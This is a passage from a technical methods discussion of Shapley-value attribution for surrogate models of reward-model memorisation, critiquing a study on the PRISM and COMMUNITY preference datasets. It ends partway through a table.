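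Attributions should be computed on pairs that the surrogate did not train on. A network with more than 170 inputs can memorise some of the noise in its training pairs, and attributions for those pairs would treat that noise as an effect of the features. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, avoided this when they predicted whether coding agents would complete a task. They split 9,191 attempts into five groups, trained boosted trees on four groups at a time, and computed Shapley values only for the fifth, so every attempt's values came from a model that had not trained on it.

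Verhoeven and colleagues set aside 1,000 pairs for calculating Shapley values and explained all the others, which appear to include the pairs the surrogate was trained on. They split the surrogate's pairs at random, whereas they split the reward models' pairs by user. The surrogate's test set therefore contains pairs from people who are also in its training set. On COMMUNITY, it can contain one of the three pairs from a single choice while the other two are in the training set.

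This probably makes the reported R² too high for new users. A combination of up to 77 traits can identify a person, so the surrogate can learn how well the reward models rank that person's choices and apply this to the person's test pairs. It can also learn noise, because the same five runs leave out all of a person's pairs. If one of those runs went badly, TG is too low for all of that person's pairs. The formula for the ceiling assumes that a surrogate cannot predict noise, so R² could then exceed the ceiling.

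Dividing the users, rather than the pairs, into five groups would solve both problems. For each group, the analyst trains surrogates for TM, TG and CM on the other four groups, then uses those surrogates to predict and explain the pairs in the held-out group. All three targets should use the same groups, so that differences between the attributions for TM and TG cannot come from the surrogates having different training pairs. A large drop in R² compared with a random split would show that the surrogate's predictions had relied on identifying individual users.

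## Computing Shapley values for the surrogate

The weights of a linear surrogate show what each feature contributes to a prediction. A network has no such weights, so the analyst instead hides all the features, reveals them one at a time and records how the prediction changes. The effect of revealing a feature such as length usually depends on which other features are already visible, so Shapley values average the change over every order. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members, and the prediction is what gets divided.

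### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the surrogate's expected prediction for a pair when only the features in the set S are visible. With nothing visible, this is the average prediction, v(∅). With everything visible, it is the prediction for that particular pair. If there are n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j. The second is the change in the prediction when j is added to S.

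No other formula satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all the features add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that always change the prediction by the same amount get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- Additivity: if one quantity is the sum of two others, a feature's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

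In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the formula to single predictions under the name SHAP. They showed that six existing attribution methods share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values satisfy a similar set of conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

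The sum can't be computed exactly for a surrogate with more than 170 inputs, because there are about 10⁵¹ sets, so software has to approximate it. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, samples sets of visible features, computes the prediction for each, and fits a weighted linear regression with one coefficient per feature. The regression gives the most weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. The coefficients estimate the Shapley values, and repeating the calculation with a new sample shows how much the estimates vary.

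Heidari and colleagues also estimate Shapley values for groups of training data rather than features. These values measure how much each group contributed to a trained model's performance, but they don't show which properties of a response matter.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented surrogate has two features. L is +1 if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and −1 if it is shorter. C is +1 if the chosen response complies more fully and −1 if it complies less. All four combinations are equally common, and the predicted scores are

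TG = 0.60 + 0.10L + 0.15C + 0.05LC

TM = 0.85 + 0.02L + 0.05C

Take TG for a pair with L = C = 1, where the prediction is 0.90. With nothing visible, the expected prediction is 0.60. If only L = 1 is visible, compliance is unknown, so the expected prediction is the average of 0.90 and 0.50, which is 0.70. If only C = 1 is visible, it is the average of 0.90 and 0.60, which is 0.75.

| Order | Length adds | Compliance adds |
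|---|---|---|
| Length first | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Compliance first | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.175 |

The two shares add up to 0.30, the difference between the prediction of 0.90 and the average of 0.60. For a pair with L = C = −1, the prediction is 0.40 and the same steps give −0.075 for length and −0.125 for compliance. These shares are smaller in magnitude because the interaction term, 0.05LC, adds 0.05 to both pairs' predictions, and the formula gives half of that to each feature.

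The spider pair, whose chosen response is shorter but complies more fully, has L = −1 and C = 1. Its predicted TG is 0.60, exactly the average, because the Shapley values for length (−0.125) and compliance (+0.125) cancel. A pair can therefore have an average prediction even when both features affect it strongly.

### Subtracting shares for unseen pairs from shares for seen pairs

CM is TM minus TG for every pair. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so v(S) for CM is also v(S) for TM minus v(S) for TG, whichever features are visible. The formula then applies the same weights to all three, which gives

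φⱼ(CM) = φⱼ(TM) − φⱼ(TG)

| Pair | TM | TG | CM | Length's share of CM | Compliance's share of CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 − 0.125 = −0.105 | 0.05 − 0.175 = −0.125 |
| L = −1, C = 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.02 + 0.125 = 0.105 | 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075 |
| L = 1, C = −1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.02 − 0.075 = −0.055 | −0.05 + 0.175 = 0.125 |
| L = −1, C = −1 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 + 0.075 = 0.055 | −0.05 + 0.125 = 0.075 |

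All CM shares are relative to the average CM of 0.25. A negative share means that the feature is associated with less memorisation than average, not that training on the pair did harm. In the top row, the models rank the pair correctly without having trained on it, so there is little left to memorise.

A CM share also has to be interpreted together with the TM and TG shares it comes from. In the spider pair, length has a CM share of +0.105 almost entirely because it lowers TG. A feature that raised TM by 0.105 and left TG unchanged would have the same CM share, but it would mark pairs on which training works unusually well, not pairs on which a general rule fails.

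The subtraction is exact only if all three sets of shares describe the same functions. Verhoeven and colleagues fitted a separate network to each target, so their shares satisfy it only approximately. Their published slopes can be used to check the approximation, because slopes obey the same subtraction. A slope is the average change in a feature's Shapley value when the feature rises by one unit. On PRISM, the subtraction agrees closely with the published CM slopes. For full compliance, it gives 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12, which is the published value. The agreement is worse on COMMUNITY. For people with at most a secondary education, the subtraction gives −0.59 + 0.82 = 0.23, but the published CM slope is 0.34. An analyst can avoid the discrepancy by fitting only the TM and TG surrogates and subtracting their shares.

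### Features that go together

In the worked example, L carries no information about C. Real features do carry information about each other, so "the expected prediction when only length is visible" can mean two things. Marginal Shapley values fill in the hidden features from a background sample of pairs, regardless of the visible features, while conditional Shapley values use only pairs that match the visible features.

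Suppose that only L = C = 1 and L = C = −1 occur, each half the time, so that fuller compliance always comes with greater length. The average TG is now 0.65. For a pair with L = C = 1, the shares are:

| Method | Expected TG, only L visible | Expected TG, only C visible | Length's share | Compliance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Conditional | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

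The marginal calculation includes the prediction for L = 1, C = −1, although no such pair exists. The conditional calculation uses only pairs that occur, so once either feature is known, the other adds nothing, and each is assigned half of the 0.25.

The data do not determine a surrogate's predictions for pairs that never occur, so those predictions are a weak basis for Shapley values. A surrogate with TG = 0.65 + 0.25L makes the same predictions on these data as the original, and so does one with TG = 0.65 + 0.25C. Marginal values give length all of the credit in the first surrogate and none in the second. Conditional values are 0.125 for both L and C in either surrogate, so they don't show which feature a surrogate uses.

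Causal knowledge can help choose between the options. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) compares them for linear models with two features. If the features are correlated only because of a common cause, causal values equal marginal ones. If one feature causes the other, its causal value also includes its indirect effect through the other. For example, if fuller compliance makes responses longer, compliance would get credit for part of length's effect.

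### Which values did the central study compute?

Verhoeven and colleagues describe their Shapley values as conditional, but they set aside 1,000 pairs for "perturbation", which suggests marginal values. The confusion probably comes from SHAP itself. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, then simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, which produces marginal values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists KernelSHAP among the methods that define conditional values but compute marginal ones.

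Computing conditional values requires either background pairs that match the visible features or a separate model of how the features vary together. A sample of 1,000 pairs would rarely contain a match once more than a few of the 170 inputs were visible, and Verhoeven and colleagues mention no separate model. The published values are therefore probably marginal. Anyone who reuses them should check whether the released code fills in hidden features directly from the 1,000 pairs.

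Marginal and conditional values also differ when a copy of the length column is added to the surrogate's inputs with its weights set to zero. The copy's marginal value is exactly zero, but its conditional value includes some of length's credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a linear model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which was not in the model, got no marginal credit but did get conditional credit because it correlates with the other features.

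### The background sample as a point of comparison

For a linear surrogate, the marginal Shapley value has a simple form:

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ in the background sample)

Suppose chosen responses are on average 10 tokens longer than rejected ones, and each extra token adds 0.002 to TG. A pair whose responses are equally long then gets a Shapley value of −0.02 for length, because its length difference is 10 tokens below average. If the background contained only pairs whose chosen response is the shorter one, the same pair's value for length would be positive.

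A random sample of 1,000 pairs is large enough to estimate the average. If predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is about 0.006. The population the sample is drawn from matters more than its size. TM and TG must also use the same background pairs, or the subtraction for CM no longer holds.

An analyst could instead compare every pair with a row of zeros. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, warn that zero is often arbitrary. In their example, the share for being male changes from 0 to −10 when only the coding of gender is reversed. Zero is meaningful for feature differences because it means the two responses match, but the warning still applies to user traits, which the surrogate receives as 0s and 1s.

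### Explaining the reward gap itself

If the surrogate predicts the reward gap between responses A and B, the analyst can use PREF-SHAP, a method made for comparisons. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) points out that if a model takes the features of two items, here the responses, as separate inputs, ordinary SHAP gives each feature two values, which can differ just because of which item comes first. PREF-SHAP hides or reveals a feature in both items at once. Each feature then gets one value, and swapping the items reverses its sign.

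When every feature is hidden, the expected gap is zero, so the shares add up to the whole gap. Under the linear reward from the previous section, the spider pair's gap of −1.96 divides into −2.36 for length and +0.40 for compliance. PREF-SHAP also has a separate calculation for context, such as the playing surface in a tennis match, and the user's traits would belong there. Hu and colleagues also designed the method to allow for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), but a reward model that scores each response separately cannot have these.

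The values for TM and TG, by contrast, explain whether the reward models agree with the person, not which response the models favour.

### From single pairs to a whole dataset

Each Shapley value is computed for one feature in one pair. Describing a dataset means summarising tens of thousands of these values, and each summary loses some information.

Verhoeven and colleagues first add up the values within each feature block. If the number of tokens has a value of +0.30 for one pair and the number of distinct words has −0.20, the division between such similar features may be arbitrary, and their sum of +0.10 is probably more stable. But if two features in a block really do have opposing effects, the sum hides this. The sum can also differ from the value the block would get if the analyst hid and revealed it as a unit. Suppose a prediction rises by 0.30 only when three features are all visible.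 Each gets 0.10, so a block containing two of them gets 0.20. If the block were treated as a single feature, it and the third feature would each get 0.15.

The mean absolute value (MAV) of a feature is the average size of its shares over all pairs, ignoring sign. In the worked example, the MAVs for TG are 0.10 for length and 0.15 for compliance. A rare feature can have a low MAV even if its effect is large where it occurs. For example, a feature that lowers TG by 0.50 in 1% of pairs has an MAV of about 0.01, the same as a feature that shifts TG by 0.01 in every pair.

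Noise raises the MAV, because errors in either direction count as positive. Noise from many features also adds up in large blocks. If 28 emotions each had an MAV of 0.01 and their shares varied independently, the block's MAV would be about 0.05. Refitting the surrogate to shuffled scores and recomputing the MAVs would show how much of each MAV comes from noise.

A feature's shares can also differ between two targets even when its MAVs are equal. On PRISM, model identity has an MAV of 0.47 for TM and 0.44 for TG. If its shares were nearly the same for both targets in every pair, its MAV for CM would be close to zero, but it is 0.45.

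Harmonic mean rank compares features within each pair. The analyst ranks them by the size of their shares, with 1 for the largest, and computes

harmonic mean rank = N / Σ(1 / rank)

over N pairs. Low ranks dominate this average. A block that comes first in half of the pairs and twelfth in the other half scores 1.85, slightly better than a block that always comes second. For single features, Verhoeven and colleagues use only the pairs in which the two responses differ, so that rare features are not at a disadvantage. This can exaggerate them instead. Refusal scores 1.07 for TM on COMMUNITY, which means that it almost always ranks first, but only about 14 pairs differ in refusal.

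The slope adds the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the feature's unit. For TG on PRISM, the type-token ratio has a slope of −0.52 and an MAV of 0.06, while the number of distinct words has a slope of +0.04 and an MAV of 0.16. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, so a difference of one unit practically never occurs. Multiplying each slope by the standard deviation of its feature makes slopes comparable. Even a strong U-shaped effect can have a slope of zero, so a plot of the shares against the feature is a useful check. Verhoeven and colleagues' printed formula relates the shares to the surrogate's output instead of to the feature, so reimplementations should follow their written description of the measure.

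### The unit of a Shapley value

Shapley values have the same unit as the surrogate's output. The MAV of 0.83 for user margin, with TM on COMMUNITY, already looked too large for a difference in probability. Numbers between 0 and 1 differ from their mean by at most 0.5 on average, so one block's MAV could reach 0.83 only if other blocks' Shapley values cancelled its own in many pairs.

The unit seems more likely to be log-odds than standard deviations of the target. If the target had been standardised, an R² of 0.63 would give the predictions a standard deviation of about 0.79, and the MAV of this one block would again be larger than the typical deviation of the whole prediction. In log-odds, a share of 0.83 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.70, but a probability of 0.90 only to 0.95.

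The analyst can use efficiency to test the computation by adding all the shares to the average prediction for a few pairs and checking that each total equals the surrogate's output. If the average TM is 0.85, the average prediction should be close to 0.85 on the probability scale, near 1.7 in log-odds and about 0 if the target was standardised. All three targets have to use the same scale. CM can be negative, so it has no log-odds, and on the log-odds scale it has to be the log-odds of TM minus the log-odds of TG. If each target were standardised separately, CM would no longer equal TM minus TG.

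### Large shares with no predictive power

Complexity, the block that includes length, has an MAV of 0.36 for TG on PRISM, second only to model identity, yet a surrogate that receives only the complexity features has an R² of 0.00. User margin has a lower MAV of 0.11, but a surrogate that receives only user margin has an R² of 0.30. If the blocks were independent and their effects additive, R² would be roughly proportional to the square of the MAV, and complexity would explain about ten times as much variance as user margin.

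Suppression could cause such a mismatch. Suppose that TG rises by 0.1 for each unit of L and falls by 0.2 for each unit of H, a measure of how hard the pair is. If L and H each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the two effects cancel and L is uncorrelated with TG. A surrogate with both features would still give L sizeable shares. But for suppression to explain the mismatch, the effects would have to cancel almost perfectly for all three targets on both datasets, because complexity's R² is never above 0.01.

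The shares might also be large without being informative, since Shapley values explain the surrogate's output whether or not it is right. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a feature's salience, rather than its information about the target, drives the explanations of trained models. That is a good reason not to treat an MAV as evidence of predictive power. However, a block that moved predictions this much without carrying information about the target would lower the full surrogate's R², which is a respectable 0.52.

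A fault in the single-block surrogates seems the more likely explanation. A network that fails to train often predicts the mean for every pair, which gives an R² of about zero. The rule-based features also have an R² of 0.00 despite an MAV of 0.25, while the dialogue acts have an R² of 0.24 with an MAV of 0.13. A plain linear regression on the standardised complexity features would test whether they predict anything, and refitting the full surrogate without them would show whether other features carry the same information.

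An older use of the Shapley formula, which Kumar and colleagues trace to the 1980s, would replace both measures. It defines v(S) as the R² of a model fitted to only the features in S, so the Shapley values divide the total R² of 0.52 among the blocks. With the twelve blocks on PRISM, this takes 4,095 fits of a small network, which is feasible, and sampling the orders in which blocks are added would reduce the number.

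### Objections to Shapley attribution

Kumar and colleagues argue that marginal and conditional values both have serious flaws. Marginal values depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. If the analyst reveals that a user is 25–34 and fills in the rest from a pair by someone older, the resulting user can be in two age groups at once. The surrogate has never been fitted to such a user. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used this weakness to build models that discriminated on real inputs but had KernelSHAP values that made them look fair. A network can also extrapolate badly by accident, so the weakness matters for reward models even though nobody is trying to fool the analyst.

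Conditional values change when the analyst adds a redundant feature. Suppose we add a word count that always agrees with L to the original example, in which L and C are independent. For the pair with L = C = 1, L and the word count get 0.058 each and compliance gets 0.183. The total for length falls from 0.125 to 0.117, although no prediction changes. Hiding and revealing L and the word count together as one block restores the 0.125, because the word count adds nothing when L is already visible.

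*True to the Model or True to the Data?* replies that marginal and conditional Shapley values suit different purposes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's most important features with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by marginal rather than conditional Shapley values, as expected, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They identified more of the 40 with conditional values, because the fitted model used only a few genes from each correlated group. Marginal values did better with a model that spread weight over correlated genes.

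A surrogate for a reward model resembles both cases. Marginal values show which inputs the surrogate uses, but the reward model may not use the same ones. For example, the surrogate may rely on distinct words where the reward model relies on tokens. It therefore makes sense to compute both kinds of value for the most important blocks. Where they differ widely, the data cannot separate the features, and the analyst has to change one of them in actual responses.

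*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that the problem extends beyond Shapley values. Suppose that two surrogates fit equally well, but one relies more on length and the other more on compliance. A ranking that is faithful to each surrogate puts length first for one and compliance first for the other, so it isn't stable across the two. No method can be both faithful and stable and still rank every pair of features. The paper proposes averaging over an ensemble of models. For a reward-model study, this means fitting the surrogate with several random seeds, averaging the shares, and treating two features as tied if their order changes from seed to seed.

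Two further papers object that Shapley values can conflict with a logical definition of relevance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, and proves that irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can get a value of exactly zero. For example, suppose a surrogate predicts 1 if the chosen response is longer or complies more fully, and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. If the chosen response is longer but complies less, length alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so compliance is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless −0.125, because poor compliance lowers the expected prediction when length is unknown. Both results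 are correct, but they measure different things, so an analyst who wants to know what would guarantee a correct ranking should not use Shapley values.

The most important objection in practice comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear corresponds to additivity, so SHAP is both. The flattening length curve that Zhao and colleagues found illustrates the problem. Where such a curve dips, a very long response still scores far above average, so length gets a large positive share, but making the response longer would lower its score. This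 cannot happen with a linear surrogate, because the sign of the weight on length determines whether added length raises or lowers the score everywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. A surrogate makes this easy. To find out whether predicted TG would fall if the chosen response were 50 tokens shorter, the analyst subtracts 50 from the length entry of each row, runs the surrogate again and averages the change.

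## Comparing what drives seen and unseen pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues compare the attributions for TM and TG and conclude that their reward models mostly memorise easy pairs, memorise accidental features of each dataset, and apply simple rules about length and compliance too widely to unseen pairs. The numbers behind each conclusion also fit other explanations, some of which can be tested with the published tables.

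### Reading the slopes

A slope is the change in a feature's Shapley value per unit of the feature. The table compares the difference between the TM and TG slopes with the CM slope that Verhoeven and colleagues published.

| Dataset | Feature | TM | TG | TM − TG | Published CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | User margin | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| PRISM | Partial compliance | 0.14 | 0.39 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
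| PRISM | Accepting the user's framing | −0.07 | −0.18 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| PRISM | Response not in English | 0.01 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| COMMUNITY | Entropy of people's choices | −1.85 | −0.71 | −1.14 | −0.83 |
| COMMUNITY | Difference in how often people chose each response | 2.28 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.17 |

The more strongly a person preferred one response, the better the models ranked the pair, and this effect was about three times as large on seen pairs as on unseen pairs. Partial compliance mattered more on unseen pairs. Its CM slope is negative because training on a pair made less difference when the chosen response was the one that partly complied. The models tended to rank such pairs correctly even without training on them.

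The negative slopes for framing mean that the models tended to give a higher score to the response that did not simply accept the user's view of the situation. So they did worse when the person had chosen the response that did accept it, and training on the pair removed more than half of this effect. The non-English responses are the clearest case of memorised exceptions, because the models did worse on unseen pairs when the person preferred the non-English response, but not on seen pairs.

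The slopes in the table have different units. For a yes/no feature, one unit is the change from no difference between the responses to only the chosen response having the feature. Moving the feature from the rejected response to the chosen one is a change of two units, which for partial compliance raises the Shapley value for TG by 0.78. For user margin in PRISM, the unit is apparently one standard deviation, because the MAV for TM is 0.35, or 0.78 times the slope, and the average distance from the mean in a normal distribution is 0.80 standard deviations. If the unit were one point on the 100-point rating scale, the MAV would be many times the slope.

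Subtracting the slopes again works better in PRISM than in COMMUNITY. In COMMUNITY, the published CM slope is weaker than the subtraction implies for entropy and stronger for the difference in choice rates. Both features measure how far people agreed, so the three surrogates may have divided the attribution between the two features differently. The totals for the whole user-margin block support this. In COMMUNITY, the block's MAV is 0.83 for TM and 0.38 for TG, a difference of 0.45, which is close to the published 0.47 for CM. MAVs can be subtracted like this when a block's shares have the same sign for both targets and are larger for TM, but not in general. The block total is therefore safer to interpret than either feature alone.

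### Comparing feature blocks

| Block | PRISM: TM | TG | CM | COMMUNITY: TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based features | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
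| Dialogue acts | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| User traits | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Politeness | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The table shows MAVs, which ignore direction. User margin is the only block with a much larger influence on seen pairs than on unseen ones. Model identity has about the same influence on both, and every other block in the table matters more on unseen pairs.

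Verhoeven and colleagues write that a high user margin predicts memorisation better than any other feature. In PRISM, whether this holds depends on the measure. Model identity has a larger MAV for CM than user margin does, but a surrogate given only model identity explains 2% of the variance in CM, compared with 21% for one given only user margin. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the single-block surrogates have their own problems.

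The 3B reward models gave almost the same ranking of blocks for CM on PRISM, with model identity, user margin, complexity and the rule-based features at the top. Their MAVs were slightly lower throughout, which Verhoeven and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of runs. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be specific to the 1B model. But the 3B experiment used the same pairs, features and training recipe, so it would also reproduce any pattern caused by them.

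### Are the easiest pairs memorised most?

Verhoeven and colleagues plotted the Shapley values for user margin in PRISM against the margin. The TM values rise steadily, while the TG values stay near zero except at extreme margins. They conclude that training widens the reward gap on pairs that are already easy, which safely lowers the loss, but that the models cannot recognise easy pairs they have not trained on. They call this misallocated memorisation, because an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise the difficult or controversial ones.

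In PRISM, however, the training loss itself contains the user margin. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of loss in *Llama 2*, a report on Meta's language models of that name. The loss for one pair is

−ln σ(reward gap − m)

where m is larger when the person's preference was stronger. Verhoeven and colleagues divided the PRISM pairs into quarters by user margin and set m to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Training pushes each gap wider with a strength of σ(m − reward gap). When the gap is 2, the push is 0.12 for a pair in the bottom quarter and 0.27 for one in the top quarter. High-margin pairs therefore continue to gain after training has almost stopped widening the gaps of the others.

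A rough calculation suggests that this could explain the whole effect in PRISM. If training widened every gap until the push was equally weak, pairs in the top quarter would end up with gaps 1.0 larger than those in the bottom quarter. Across the full range of margins, that is a slope of 0.35 per standard deviation if the margins are bell-shaped, and about 0.30 if they are strongly skewed. The published CM slope is 0.30. The comparison holds only if the Shapley values are in log-odds, as their size suggests, and three epochs may not widen all the gaps that far. Even so, the PRISM result is only weak evidence that reward models in general memorise easy pairs.

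The direction of this effect depends on whether the user margin is added or subtracted, and the formula that Verhoeven and colleagues print seems to contain two errors. It subtracts the chosen response's score from itself, which leaves no reward gap, and it adds the margin instead of subtracting it. For a top-quarter pair with a gap of 2, adding the margin would weaken the push to 0.05, so training would favour low-margin pairs. These errors are probably misprints, because Verhoeven and colleagues cite *Llama 2* for the method and trained their models with Hugging Face's TRL library. The library's documentation, *Reward Modeling*, describes the margin as an option that follows *Llama 2*, and an older copy of the trainer code (Hugging Face, 2023) subtracts it.

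The description of COMMUNITY training contains another apparent misprint. It says that the loss does include a user margin, then notes that COMMUNITY has no ratings. The note makes sense only if the sentence should say "do not". The trainer code also omits the margin term when the dataset has no margin column. Anyone repeating the study should confirm both points in the released code.

The effect also appears in COMMUNITY, so the margin term cannot be the whole explanation. But the user margin there is an estimate from the choices of other people who answered the same prompt, which creates a different problem. Suppose that ten people compare responses A and B, and six choose A. A reward model that gives each response one score has the same gap for all ten people, so if it gives A a probability of 0.6, it gives B 0.4. That is the best it can do on these pairs, and the average TM is then

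0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If all ten had chosen A, TM could approach 1. Because the model cannot memorise two opposite choices between the same responses, TM must fall as disagreement rises, however the model distributes its memorisation.

The published values for COMMUNITY also seem too large given how the dataset was built. Only about 2% of conversations began with a prepared prompt. If entropy runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for all other pairs, a slope of −1.85 gives an MAV of at most about 0.07, but the published MAV is 0.41. Either many more pairs share a prompt, or Verhoeven and colleagues filled in the missing values in another way. The COMMUNITY result can't settle the question until that is clear.

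Other studies give partial support. *Llama 2* compares reward models with and without the margin term on held-out pairs grouped by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. The larger of its two margins ranges from 0 to 3.

| Held-out accuracy (%) | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin term | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 |
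| Large margin term | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 |

The margin term changes accuracy by less than two points, while the strength of the preference changes it by about 25 points, with or without the term. These reward models could recognise easy pairs they had not trained on. Touvron and colleagues had over a million comparisons from annotators who followed written guidelines, and trained for one epoch because longer training could overfit. The weak effect of user margin on TG in PRISM may therefore come from PRISM's smaller dataset, the personal ratings or the extra epochs, rather than from training on preference pairs itself.

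*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) comes closer to the finding of Verhoeven and colleagues. For the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss fell faster than for the rest, while the loss on validation pairs rose. This would be expected if training widens the gaps on easy pairs without improving the general rule. The study also found that soft labels, which replace the target probability of 1 with a lower one, helped with these pairs. With a target of 0.9, for example, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so widening the gap further no longer reduces the loss.

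The margin term is not standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the same formula with a minus sign and reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank with scale. An analyst should find out which loss a reward model used before comparing its attributions with those for PRISM.

Even if reward models do memorise easy pairs most, this isn't obviously a poor use of their capacity. A person who rates two responses 52 and 50 might well reverse the order the next day, and memorising that choice would mostly fit noise. Touvron and colleagues also found that annotators agreed less often about similar responses. Some low-margin pairs do contain a subtle distinction worth remembering, but user margin doesn't distinguish these from nearly arbitrary choices. Most pairs had a high TM by the end of training, so the attributions don't show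 that easy pairs displaced difficult ones. Testing that would require removing the easy pairs and checking whether the models then memorise more of the others.

### Model identity and recruitment wave

Model identity can have a large MAV for CM even when its MAVs for TM and TG are nearly equal, because it affects seen and unseen scores in different pairs. The invented shares below, for three equally common kinds of pair, come close to the published values.

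| Pair | Share of TM | Share of TG | Share of CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generally preferred model wrote the chosen response | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| The generally preferred model wrote the rejected response | −0.05 | −0.65 | 0.60 |
| One model wrote both responses | −0.65 | 0.00 | −0.65 |
| MAV | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Verhoeven and colleagues report that when the person rejected the response from the better-liked model, the held-out score fell sharply and the training score only moderately. The training score fell most when one model had written both responses. They conclude that the reward models associate each model's style with human preference and memorise the cases that contradict this association.

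Part of the block's influence probably does not come from recognising a model. In PRISM, both responses come from the same model only in the later turns of a conversation, so the model-identity features also separate opening turns from later ones. Two responses from the same model also tend to be similar, which makes them harder to rank and perhaps harder to memorise. Adding the turn number and a measure of similarity to the surrogate would show how much of the block's influence remains after accounting for both.

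Model identity may also reflect real quality. Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the 21 models by their average user rating and by their average reward, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between users and reward models, τ ranged from 0.81 to 0.85, so each reward model agreed with users on the order of at least 190 of the 210 model pairs. Users' ratings were also fairly consistent, in that models rated highly when their responses won tended to be rated highly when their responses lost (τ = 0.69).

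This agreement does not show what the reward models detect, because a reward model would rank the 21 models much as users do whether it detected accurate and relevant answers or only each model's habitual phrases. The low held-out scores on pairs where the better-liked model loses do not show this either. Such a loss may be due to an unusually poor response, but it may also be due to an unusual user or a careless rating, and even a good reward model would get many of these pairs wrong.

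When one model wrote both responses in a pair, model identity cannot help the reward models choose between them. Held-out accuracy on these pairs therefore shows how well the reward models can judge without it, and measuring this needs no new training. Same-model pairs are probably harder even apart from this, so they should be compared with different-model pairs that have similar user margins.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues provide independent evidence that style matters. In *One Bias After Another*, they measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found a bias towards the styles of particular language models, as well as persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The style bias makes it more plausible that reward models use the identity of the model that wrote a response as a shortcut, although the study did not compare seen pairs with unseen ones.

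In COMMUNITY, which has only one response model, the accidental feature is how people joined the study. The user trait with the largest effect is having at most a secondary education, which is associated with lower scores, especially on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or topics, but almost all of its members joined in a second recruitment wave meant to include more people with less education.

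| Share of COMMUNITY users (%) | At most secondary | Some post-secondary | Post-secondary degree | Some or complete graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
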